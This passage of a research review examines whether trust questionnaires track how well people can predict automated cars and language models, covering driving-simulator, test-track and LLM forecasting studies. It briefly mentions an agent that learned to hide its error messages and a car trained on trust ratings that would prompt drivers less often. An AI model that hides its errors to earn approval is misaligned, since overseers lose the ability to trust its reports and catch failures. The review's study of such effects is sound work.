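Ines's trust is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution. She trusts the car 16 points too little on the motorway and 23 points too much at the roadworks, where it matters most. Karl trusts it 4 or 5 points too little everywhere, so his average calibration is worse, but he knows where to hold the wheel more tightly. His trust has temporal specificity if it drops as he passes the first traffic cone, and functional specificity if he keeps a separate estimate for the brakes.

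On a questionnaire that produces one overall score, Ines would score as slightly more trusting than Karl and, measured against the car's average, as better calibrated. The score would not show that Karl is probably the safer driver.

### What people report when they agree

The trust questionnaire researchers use most often grew out of *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 report for the US Air Force by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues. People rate 12 statements, none of which mentions predictability, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system".

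Popularity is a poor guide to quality here. Experts for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots and automation, check how researchers developed each scale, and this one meets six of their 13 criteria. Its developers tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and the reviewers could not establish whether anyone had tested the statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. Researchers also keep rewording it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undo a scale's validation.

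Körber's newer questionnaire does ask about predictability. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 statements and awards it eight of the 13 criteria. Four of the statements form a subscale called "understanding/predictability":

- "The system state was always clear to me."
- "The system reacts unpredictably."
- "I was able to understand why things happened."
- It is difficult to identify what the system will do next.

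Agreement with the negative statements counts against the system. The four statements are about as direct a measure of perceived predictability as the trust literature offers, but only the last concerns what will happen. A driver who says that the system state was always clear may be describing the dashboard. People can understand in hindsight why a car swerved, even if they would never have foreseen it. Someone who denies that the system reacts unpredictably is reporting that nothing surprised them on the roads they drove. None of the statements specifies a situation or requires a forecast that could turn out wrong.

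The answers also can't be used to calculate a prediction gap, because they are ratings on a scale, while measured predictability is a percentage. Someone who marks 6 out of 7 hasn't claimed to predict correctly 86% of the time.

Researchers disagree about what the negative statements add. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and had them fill in the Jian scale. The answers fitted two separate dimensions, trust and distrust, better than a single dimension running from one to the other, which would mean that a person can score high on both. But *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) suggests that the second dimension may be an artefact, because people tend to respond differently to negatively worded statements whatever the topic. If trust and distrust are separate, averaging all 12 answers into one score could give the same result for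 a driver with mixed feelings and a driver with no strong feelings.

### How closely trust follows the machine

Two simulator experiments at Ulm University tracked trust minute by minute, using a shortened German version of the Jian scale. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while their car drove and overtook by itself on a motorway. Among those whose car worked throughout the main drive, average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 out of 7. For the others, the car malfunctioned halfway through, pulled onto the hard shoulder and stopped. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, returned to 5.7 after one more successful overtaking manoeuvre, and ended at 6.0. The final difference between the groups could easily be chance, but a few minutes after the malfunction, the people who had experienced it trusted the car no less on average than those who hadn't.

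Trust also fell when the car correctly prompted the driver to take over at the limit of what it could handle. The first prompt caused a temporary dip. After the second, near the end, the trouble-free group's trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 and stayed there at the next measurement. A developer who trained a car on these ratings would therefore have a reason to make it prompt drivers less often, similar to how the agent learned to hide its error messages.

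The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether a warning would help. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and they practised with a malfunction. When the car later malfunctioned, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 among people without this preparation, but only from 5.8 to 5.7 among those who had it. The preparation didn't noticeably lower initial trust. The groups had only 11 and 12 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if the result holds, trust scores alone can't distinguish a driver who expected the failure from one who never noticed it, because both could report steady trust.

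The Ulm researchers also measured perceived predictability with a separate four-item scale. Its correlation with trust ranged from 0.26 to 0.63, so the two ratings shared between 7% and 40% of their variation. The two are clearly related, but a trust score is a poor substitute for asking about predictability directly.

People trust a system more as they use it, but they don't necessarily understand it better. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes an experiment on real roads in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. All the drivers had read the manual, but they tended to forget limitations they never encountered on the road. Drivers may therefore feel familiar with a car partly because they have forgotten its limitations. The paper recommends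 measuring experience by the number of different situations a driver has encountered, rather than by time or distance.

### How closely behaviour follows trust

A trust score would be useful for safety, even if drivers' trust rested on a mistaken belief, as long as it predicted which drivers were about to stop watching the road. The evidence that it does is mixed.

*Trust in automated vehicles* cites a simulator experiment that found a strong relationship between people's reported trust and how often they looked up to monitor the car. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) found a weaker one between reported trust and performance on a tablet task. Its participants, 26 students in South Korea, sat in a simulated Level 3 car, which drives itself but can signal the driver to take over. They tapped circles on a tablet until the signal came, which happened four times. Students who reported more trust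 tapped more circles, with a correlation of 0.43, so trust accounted for about 19% of the variation in tapping. The reported p-value, below 0.001, looks too small, since it should be about 0.03 with 26 people. This suggests that the researchers counted each person's four stretches of driving as independent observations.

Trust rose, although the paper's title suggests that it collapsed. Students who started with low trust gained 1.4 points on a seven-point scale by the third takeover, and those who started high gained 0.7. A small dip at the fourth, which involved a jaywalking pedestrian, could be chance. The paper treats the narrowing gap between the groups as a sign of calibration, which doesn't follow. The researchers split the groups at the median of their first trust score, and people who score unusually low once tend to score higher the next time anyway. They also never compared trust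 with how reliable the car was. The simulated car requested a takeover every time one was needed, so higher trust may have been justified, but trust would probably have risen in the same way if the car had been about to fail on the fifth occasion.

Reported trust had no detectable link with how fast the students took over. They were about as quick on the fourth request as on the first, although the data don't rule out a slowdown of up to 0.47 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 13 metres. The earlier findings that the paper reviews are mixed. In one experiment, drivers who could see how uncertain the system was trusted it less and took over faster than drivers who couldn't. If the uncertainty display did improve safety, a developer choosing between dashboards by trust score would have rejected the safer one. Another experiment found no reliable effect of initial trust on takeover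 speed.

People who are more trusting of automation in general can even be better at detecting its failures. Lee and See describe an experiment that sorted people by their score on a complacency questionnaire, which measures how readily someone trusts automation in general. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the highest scorers detected 53% of its failures and the lowest scorers detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but they say this needs further investigation. Predicting reliance from general attitudes is difficult partly because reliance also depends on other things, such as how confident people are in their own skill.

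### What drivers believe about their own cars

Trust questionnaires are good at tracking attitudes. Repeated ratings can show that trust dropped after a breakdown, that one driver is warier than another, or that people feel surer of one design than of its rival. But finding out whether any of these people are right requires comparing their answers with facts about the machine.

Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, did this for about the simplest fact available, whether the car has the system at all. They surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from model year 2021 or later, all of which came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard, according to a *Consumer Reports* guide. Yet 17.1% of owners said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping. Owners of newer cars did better. For lane keeping, the share who answered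 correctly rose from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models.

Owners were more often wrong about lane keeping than about adaptive cruise control, but they were slightly more confident in their answers about it. For lane keeping, 77.5% said they were "very" or "fully" confident, compared with 73.4% for adaptive cruise control. The totals imply that at least 102 people were both confident and wrong about lane keeping. When the researchers asked why they felt so sure, confident owners who were right mostly said they had used the system, while those who were wrong were more likely to tick "I don't know".

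Confidence was still informative, since accuracy rose with it for both systems. Mohammad and colleagues also conclude that the most confident owners were overconfident, especially about lane keeping. That conclusion is less secure because it compares a five-point scale with percentages, and nobody has established what percentage "very confident" stands for. Asking owners to estimate the chance that they were right would have solved the problem.

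The design could also detect only one kind of mistake, which was not knowing about a system the car had. Every car had both systems, so an owner who guessed "yes" was always correct, and nobody could wrongly believe in a system that wasn't there. That false belief is probably more dangerous. A driver who doesn't know the car has lane keeping steers as usual and may be surprised when the wheel moves, but a driver who wrongly believes the car has it may wait for a correction that never comes.

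*Evidence review exploring human factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Cretch, Spray and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK Department for Transport, selected 59 studies of Level 2 systems from 6,210 papers. It found that drivers had a limited understanding of what the systems could do and of their own responsibilities, and overestimated the systems' abilities. Trust varied with the type of technology, its reliability and the driving conditions, so it depends to some extent on the system itself. Inappropriate levels of trust were associated with reduced attention and slower responses. But a researcher can't tell from a trust score alone whether the trust is inappropriate, because that also depends on what the system can do.

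A driver can confirm from a specification sheet that a car has lane keeping, but it is much harder to know what the system will do at the next set of roadworks. Only a test of drivers' predictions can show whether they know how it will behave.

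## Experiments on whether people can predict AI as well as they think

Kandul and colleagues ran a test of this kind with spacecraft instead of cars. Their 119 participants, all university students in Switzerland, first played 30 rounds of a game in which they had to land a craft between two flags. Most never landed once, and only 10.5% of all attempts succeeded. The participants then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI and 20 by a skilled human. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and participants guessed whether the craft would land. Afterwards they estimated how many of their 20 guesses about each pilot had been right. They could earn money for good guesses and estimates, but they got no feedback during the task, so they could not keep count of their correct guesses.

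Some students knew whether the AI or the human was flying, and others didn't. The table shows how often their guesses were right.

| | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, pilot unknown | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, pilot unknown | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The AI was harder to predict in every row. With 60% of the recorded landings succeeding, students who knew who was flying were right about 59% of the time for the AI and 68% for the human. Across both groups, the gap was about 9 percentage points. Knowing who was flying had no detectable effect, so Kandul and colleagues attributed the result to the AI's unusual way of landing rather than to people's ideas about AI.

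Guessing "success" every time would have scored 60%, slightly better than the students did for the AI. (None of them did this, and without feedback they had no way to learn the success rate.) Watching helped them a little, since they forecast success for 62% of the AI landings that succeeded and 46% of those that failed. That is a small difference given that they had seen at least half of each landing.

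The students didn't notice that the AI was harder to predict than the human. The published regression implies that the average student claimed about 61% accuracy for both pilots, which makes the prediction gap about 3 points for the AI and −6 for the human. Their beliefs about the AI were therefore close to right on average, but an evaluator who compared the pilots on perceived predictability would have rated them equal.

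Kandul and colleagues suggest that the task's difficulty may have helped the students judge their own forecasts. The match could also be luck, because someone who expects to do "a bit better than guessing" on every pilot will be right about any pilot they happen to predict that well.

Students who were better at the game were more confident in their forecasts, but no more accurate at forecasting either pilot. A student who landed 10 percentage points more often estimated their own forecasting accuracy about 2 points higher. The study measured skill rather than assigning it, so it can't show that practice causes overconfidence. Still, the result raises doubts about choosing skilled operators to supervise a machine because they know the job.

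The game was easier than real supervision in one way, because 40% of the landings failed. If a car fails on one trip in 1,000, someone who always expects success will be right 99.9% of the time and will never foresee a failure.

### What one answer tells people about the next

Unlike a lunar lander, which does only one thing, a chatbot is used for many tasks, so people have to guess from a few answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. They argue that a more capable model can serve its users worse if its abilities don't match what people infer.

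They give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Suppose a user has ten questions of each type. After trying model A, the user sees that it can only do arithmetic, asks the ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. After trying model B, the user assumes that it can do all mathematics, asks all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers. Model B's success rate is only 67%, although it can do everything model A can. It also gave the user twice as many right answers, so whether it is worse overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

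Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers searched for pairs that did change people's minds. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would do so. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT correctly picked out the first 81% of the time.

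According to BERT's predictions, people revise their view of a model more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% of the time, against 32%). If a model answers a basic question about color correctly, people don't expect it to do better at chemistry, but if it answers incorrectly, they are more likely to revise their view. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it can fail badly with language models. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly tracked soccer players swapping positions in one question and failed on a nearly identical one. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but couldn't tell which of two characters had done something clearly wrong when one had stabbed someone and the other had taken away a child's games.

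Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well they matched people's expectations. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the probability people gave to a right answer, the score for one question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The researchers add this up over many questions and divide by the highest possible total. α sets how much wrong answers matter. An α of 1 suits someone who will use a model that is more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who insists on 99%. With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. With the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

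The paper concludes that larger models can create false confidence when the stakes are high, but the evidence for this reversal is weaker than it sounds. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions that the model got wrong. It compares models error by error, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer errors. The scores also differ by only about one point in 100, and they come from 500 sampled pairs, with BERT used in place of people. The more striking result is that people's estimated confidence in answers that turned out to be wrong averaged roughly 60% for every model.

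### Errors where people don't expect them

Those models are now old, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes. How well someone can foresee failures also depends on whether the remaining mistakes occur where people would look for them.

Lexin Zhou, lead author of *Predictable artificial intelligence*, also led an earlier study in *Nature*, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024). It found that questions people find easy were also easier for the models, so human intuitions about difficulty had some predictive value. But even for the larger and more heavily trained models, there was no range of easy questions on which either the models never failed or people reliably spotted the failures. A summary on Library Learning Space adds that these models were more accurate overall, but when they didn't give a right answer, they were more likely than older models to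 give a wrong one instead of avoiding the question, which would at least have alerted the user to a problem. In an AlphaGalileo press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, argued that user supervision can't solve the problem because people rely on models too much and miss wrong answers.

The researchers later published dozens of examples of the same problems in models released too late for the paper, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples, which the researchers describe as anecdotal, show that the problems still occurred in late 2024, but not how often.

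A more recent result points the other way, at least for one type of puzzle. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on 160 problems that involve inferring a likely explanation. The models tended to fail on the same problems as people, and the correlation between their success rates was 0.67. People answered correctly 85% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 49% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong.

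If this pattern holds more widely, someone who finds a problem hard has good reason to doubt the model's answer. But people don't always know when a problem is hard. On the problems that DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, got wrong, people were right 48% of the time. Many of the others presumably made the same mistake as the model and would have seen nothing wrong with its answer. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask anyone to predict the models' answers.

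The strongest current models still occasionally fail tasks that people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every try and every variant, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. At least one try succeeded in each family, so the models could do every type of task but didn't do it every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

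The drop from about 97% to 86% is roughly what independent errors would produce. If passing a family takes four right answers, and a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each one right, it will pass about 89% of families. If the errors had been concentrated in a few families that a model always failed, the two percentages would have been nearly the same. Users could handle concentrated errors more easily, by learning to avoid those tasks. When errors are scattered, a user who sees a model count the mugs correctly learns little about whether it will miscount them next time.

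Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so these failure rates don't describe everyday use. They also measured the models' consistency rather than anyone's forecasts.

### Longer explanations and more confidence

People usually judge a chatbot's answer from the text around it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much that text reveals about whether the answer is right. Their 301 American participants read questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which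 users don't normally see.

If people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, they will rate the right one as more likely to be correct half the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. So the models' internal states held a fair amount of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

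Participants also overestimated how often GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered the exam questions correctly. The size of this error is hard to interpret because the researchers chose questions to spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, which meant including many that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 got 55% right and PaLM2 got 50%. People who based their expectations on everyday chatbot use would look overconfident on such a set.

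A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. They opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and ranged from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation of roughly 64 to 115 words. Participants gave lower estimates when the model sounded unsure and higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference that could be due to chance. Length is therefore pure appearance in the effort model described earlier, and a developer who trained a model to raise this kind of confidence would get longer explanations.

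Steyvers and colleagues also looked for a remedy by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model had assigned its answer a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to do better than the model. When participants overruled the model across the exam experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A warning of a likely error is more useful to someone who can look up the answer.

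### Whether explanations improve forecasts

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether a model's explanation helps people predict its next answer, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. This is different from helping people decide whether to believe an answer. In one of their examples, GPT-4 says that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says the opposite.

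In the test, language models first write related questions for each explanation. People then judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each question and, if so, which one. Finally, the researchers put the questions to the model being tested and count how often it gives the implied answer. On yes-or-no questions that the explanation seemed to settle, GPT-3.5 gave the implied answer about 77% of the time and GPT-4 between 81% and 84%, where guessing would give 50%. Even when people thought the explanation told them what the model would say, they were wrong about one time in five.

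Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logical they seemed. Plausibility barely correlated with how well an explanation predicted the model's answers (0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method). The researchers infer that RLHF may not produce explanations that help people predict a model.

The true correlation is probably stronger than the near-zero figure suggests. The language models wrote ten related questions per explanation, and people could infer an answer to only about six. A score based on six yes-or-no results is very noisy, and noise pulls correlations toward zero. But a strong relationship would probably still have shown up, so the result is good evidence that people can't pick out the informative explanations by how convincing they sound.

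Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured confidence and accuracy in the same people. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance.

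Accuracy depended much more on how the researchers had altered the question. When they changed a quantifier, for example from "all" to "some", volunteers were right 82% of the time without an explanation, often just by assuming that the answer would stay the same. When the new question reversed an assumption in the original, they were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one. One volunteer wrote that the explanation applied "if all conditions align", but that a condition had changed, so the model's answer was unclear. In other cases an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

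The abstract's claim that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy is too generous, because accuracy fell slightly for one of the seven types of altered question and stayed the same for another. Part of the rise in confidence may have come from having a second look, since the volunteers seem to have seen the same questions twice. As with the trust questionnaires, the rating scale makes it impossible to calculate a prediction gap. Even so, confidence rose by more than a point while accuracy rose by two percentage points, which is what one would expect if explanations mainly increase the feeling of understanding.

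Hong and Roth also had language models make the same predictions, and explanations helped them far more, by an average of about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 31 for a weak one. These models agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. A developer who replaced human forecasters with a language model could therefore overestimate how much an explanation helps people. GPT-4 was already an old model by 2026, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can predict the systems they use now.

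### From forecasting errors to catching them

A supervisor has to notice when a system is wrong, and being able to predict its decisions may not be enough. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared the two abilities using photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each meal was above a certain percentage, and was wrong about six of them. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

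| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the AI's decision that were right | 64% | 64% |
| Forecasters who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| People judging meals who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Own judgements that were right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who judged the meals themselves preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. A designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the less safe version. Measuring predictability wouldn't have helped either, because forecasts were equally accurate with both explanations. The forecasters preferred the safer version, but they were predicting the AI rather than judging meals.

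Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to forecast the AI's decision, but when judging a meal they can skip it and accept the AI's advice. The ingredient list took more thought, so people may have skipped it more often. If this is right, a forecasting test could overstate how well people supervise a system in practice, because the test makes them pay attention.

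The forecasters also did worse than if they had always expected the AI to be right. The researchers showed them the true fat content of every meal, so they could have followed that rule and scored 75%. Instead they scored 64%, and only about 40% when the explanation contained a mistake, such as identifying beets as bacon.

Adding explanations to the AI's advice improved both people's performance and their feelings about the AI. People who received explanations with the advice judged 74% of meals correctly, compared with 68% for those who received advice alone and 46% for those with no AI. They also reported more trust and a slightly better understanding of how the AI worked. Feelings and performance diverged only when people compared one type of explanation with another. Only 65 people saw the explanations while judging meals, and each saw just a few errors of each type, but the researchers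 repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

People may also see a system fail and follow it anyway. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room, and then they set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes before. In a further trial, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the way they had come in. Smoke and alarms leave little time to think, and some participants may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger. Nobody asked them beforehand how well they could predict the robot, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they had forgotten its mistakes, excused them, or followed it despite remembering them.

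## Track and road experiments with driver assistance

Drivers' use of the wheel and pedals shows what they expect the car to do. Someone who expects it to brake for an obstacle can sit still, while someone who doesn't will grab the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments in which researchers at Volvo Cars tested what drivers do when a car drives almost perfectly for half an hour and then doesn't react to something in its lane. The 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs didn't involve developing automated driving.

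### Eyes on the road, and still a crash

On a test track near Gothenburg with no other traffic, each participant sat behind the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object earlier, on a curve 11 to 14 seconds away from it, but the car in front then hid it again.

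| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Object | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Short text | None | Inflatable car | None (the car braked) |
| 16 | Two-page manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 |
| 15 | Classroom training | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 |
| 15 | Classroom training | Eyes | Bag | 4 |
| 15 | Classroom training | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 |
| 15 | Classroom training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 |

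The 30 drivers without reminders had read that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it anyway. All of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds at a time, and 11 looked away for more than eight. One driver looked at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked, but drivers had little time to react, because the car braked two seconds before impact, only about a second after the object came back into view. Telling drivers that the car could drive itself also practically encouraged them to relax.

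The other 76 drivers had to act because the car neither braked nor warned them about the object. To imitate an automatic driver monitoring system, a test leader watched each driver's face on video and triggered a dashboard message when the driver looked away for too long. Thirty of these drivers also got a message whenever they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds.

The reminders made drivers look at the road more, as intended. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, drivers with reminders were looking at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers without them. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the bag or the inflatable car.

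Requiring hands on the wheel didn't visibly help. Among the drivers with classroom training, nine of 30 crashed with the requirement and seven of 30 without it. The groups were small, though, and by a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more.

Victor and colleagues stress that the drivers who crashed had their eyes on the object, but looking away seems to have contributed. In the classroom-trained groups, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't crash.

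### A wrong prediction about the car

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes mainly to what they call expectation mismatch, in which the driver wrongly predicts that the car will deal with the object. A driver can read the road correctly, seeing the bag and knowing that it is in the lane, and have both hands on the wheel, yet still do nothing because the car seems to be in control. One driver who hit the bag had almost steered, but "thought the car would steer away from the bag".

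Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. They report that 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. The comparable figure for the drivers who avoided the object is unclear. The paper says that 74% of them "did expect or were uncertain about" an intervention by the car, but the sentence may be missing a "not".

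A mismatch like this can be fatal yet barely change a driver's average prediction gap. In an invented example, a driver makes 300 forecasts about bends and changes of speed, is 99% confident in each, and gets them all right. The driver is then 95% confident that the car will avoid the bag, but the car hits the bag and crashes. Average confidence across the 301 forecasts is 99.0% and accuracy is 99.7%, so the driver looks slightly underconfident overall.

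After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, from 1 to 7. Those who crashed gave an average of 6.2 and those who didn't gave 3.8. Pipkorn and colleagues also sorted the drivers by trust:

| Trust in the car | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

Every driver who crashed had reported high trust, but more than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object. An alarm based on the trust score would have flagged every driver who crashed, but slightly more than half of its warnings would have been false.

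Even that is probably too optimistic, because the drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just grabbed the wheel is likely to say they didn't trust the car, and someone who sat still is likely to explain this by saying they trusted it. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may have influenced the answers. To find out whether trust predicts crashes, researchers would have to ask drivers, before the object appears, how much they trust the car to handle that kind of object.

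The timing of drivers' reactions is stronger evidence. Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to note when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. High-trust and low-trust drivers looked surprised at about the same time, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But the typical high-trust driver began steering only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. This suggests that many high-trust drivers noticed something was wrong and then waited. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

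Pipkorn and colleagues propose an explanation based on how objects seem to grow as a driver approaches them. Normally, a driver who sees an obstacle growing faster than expected will brake or steer. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth, because the obstacle should keep growing until the braking takes effect. By the time it is clear that the car isn't braking, it may be too late to steer.

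This explanation fits the delay but remains untested, and trust can't be the only factor. High-trust drivers who avoided the object steered only slightly later than low-trust drivers. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also tended to look surprised later than those who didn't, although that difference could be due to chance. Some who crashed may have noticed the object too late. Several drivers said they hadn't perceived it until the car in front swerved, even though their eyes had pointed towards it earlier.

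When Victor and colleagues asked the drivers who crashed why they had trusted the car so much, many said they had felt safe during the drive. The car had kept its lane, held a steady distance and made no errors. That was good reason to expect it to keep doing so, but hardly evidence that its sensors would detect a garbage bag. Lee and See would call this poor functional specificity, because the drivers extended their trust in the steering to the obstacle detection.

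A smoother car could also be more dangerous to supervise. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would probably steer more often and trust the car less if it kept its lane less precisely. They recommend designing Level 2 cars so that trust stays low enough for drivers to react but high enough for them to use the system. A developer who trained a car to raise trust or perceived predictability would be working against this recommendation.

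The experiments had no control group driving manually, so they can't show how many of the 21 crashes the automation caused. Three seconds is short notice for any driver, although Victor and colleagues say most participants avoided the object easily. The inflatable car didn't look like a real one, and some drivers who hit the bag said a crash in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous. On a real road they might have grabbed the wheel sooner. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash in traffic, which only crash records can show. The experiments are better evidence that a driver can pass an attention check and still be wrong about what the car will do.

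### What drivers hear about the car

The 60 people with classroom training spent half an hour learning the car's limitations, usually between a day and two weeks before the drive. A video showed them that the car didn't detect obstacles in the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Sixteen of them (27%) still crashed, compared with 31% of the drivers who had only read a manual. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless driving may override what people learned in a classroom.

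Seeing the car make a mistake didn't reliably help either. Fifteen minutes before the 16 participants who had read the manual reached the bag, their car drifted into the next lane, and six of them did nothing. Five of the 16 later hit the bag. Perhaps those five had regained their trust by then, or perhaps a steering error didn't make them doubt the car's ability to avoid obstacles.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested the effect of instructions more directly in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They gave 96 drivers in Virginia a modified Infiniti Q50 whose automatic steering worked either well or less well. They told half of the drivers that the steering would handle most highway curves and rarely need help, and the other half that it might have difficulty with curves. They paired each description with both versions of the steering,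 so some drivers got an accurate description and others got one that overstated or understated what the steering could do.

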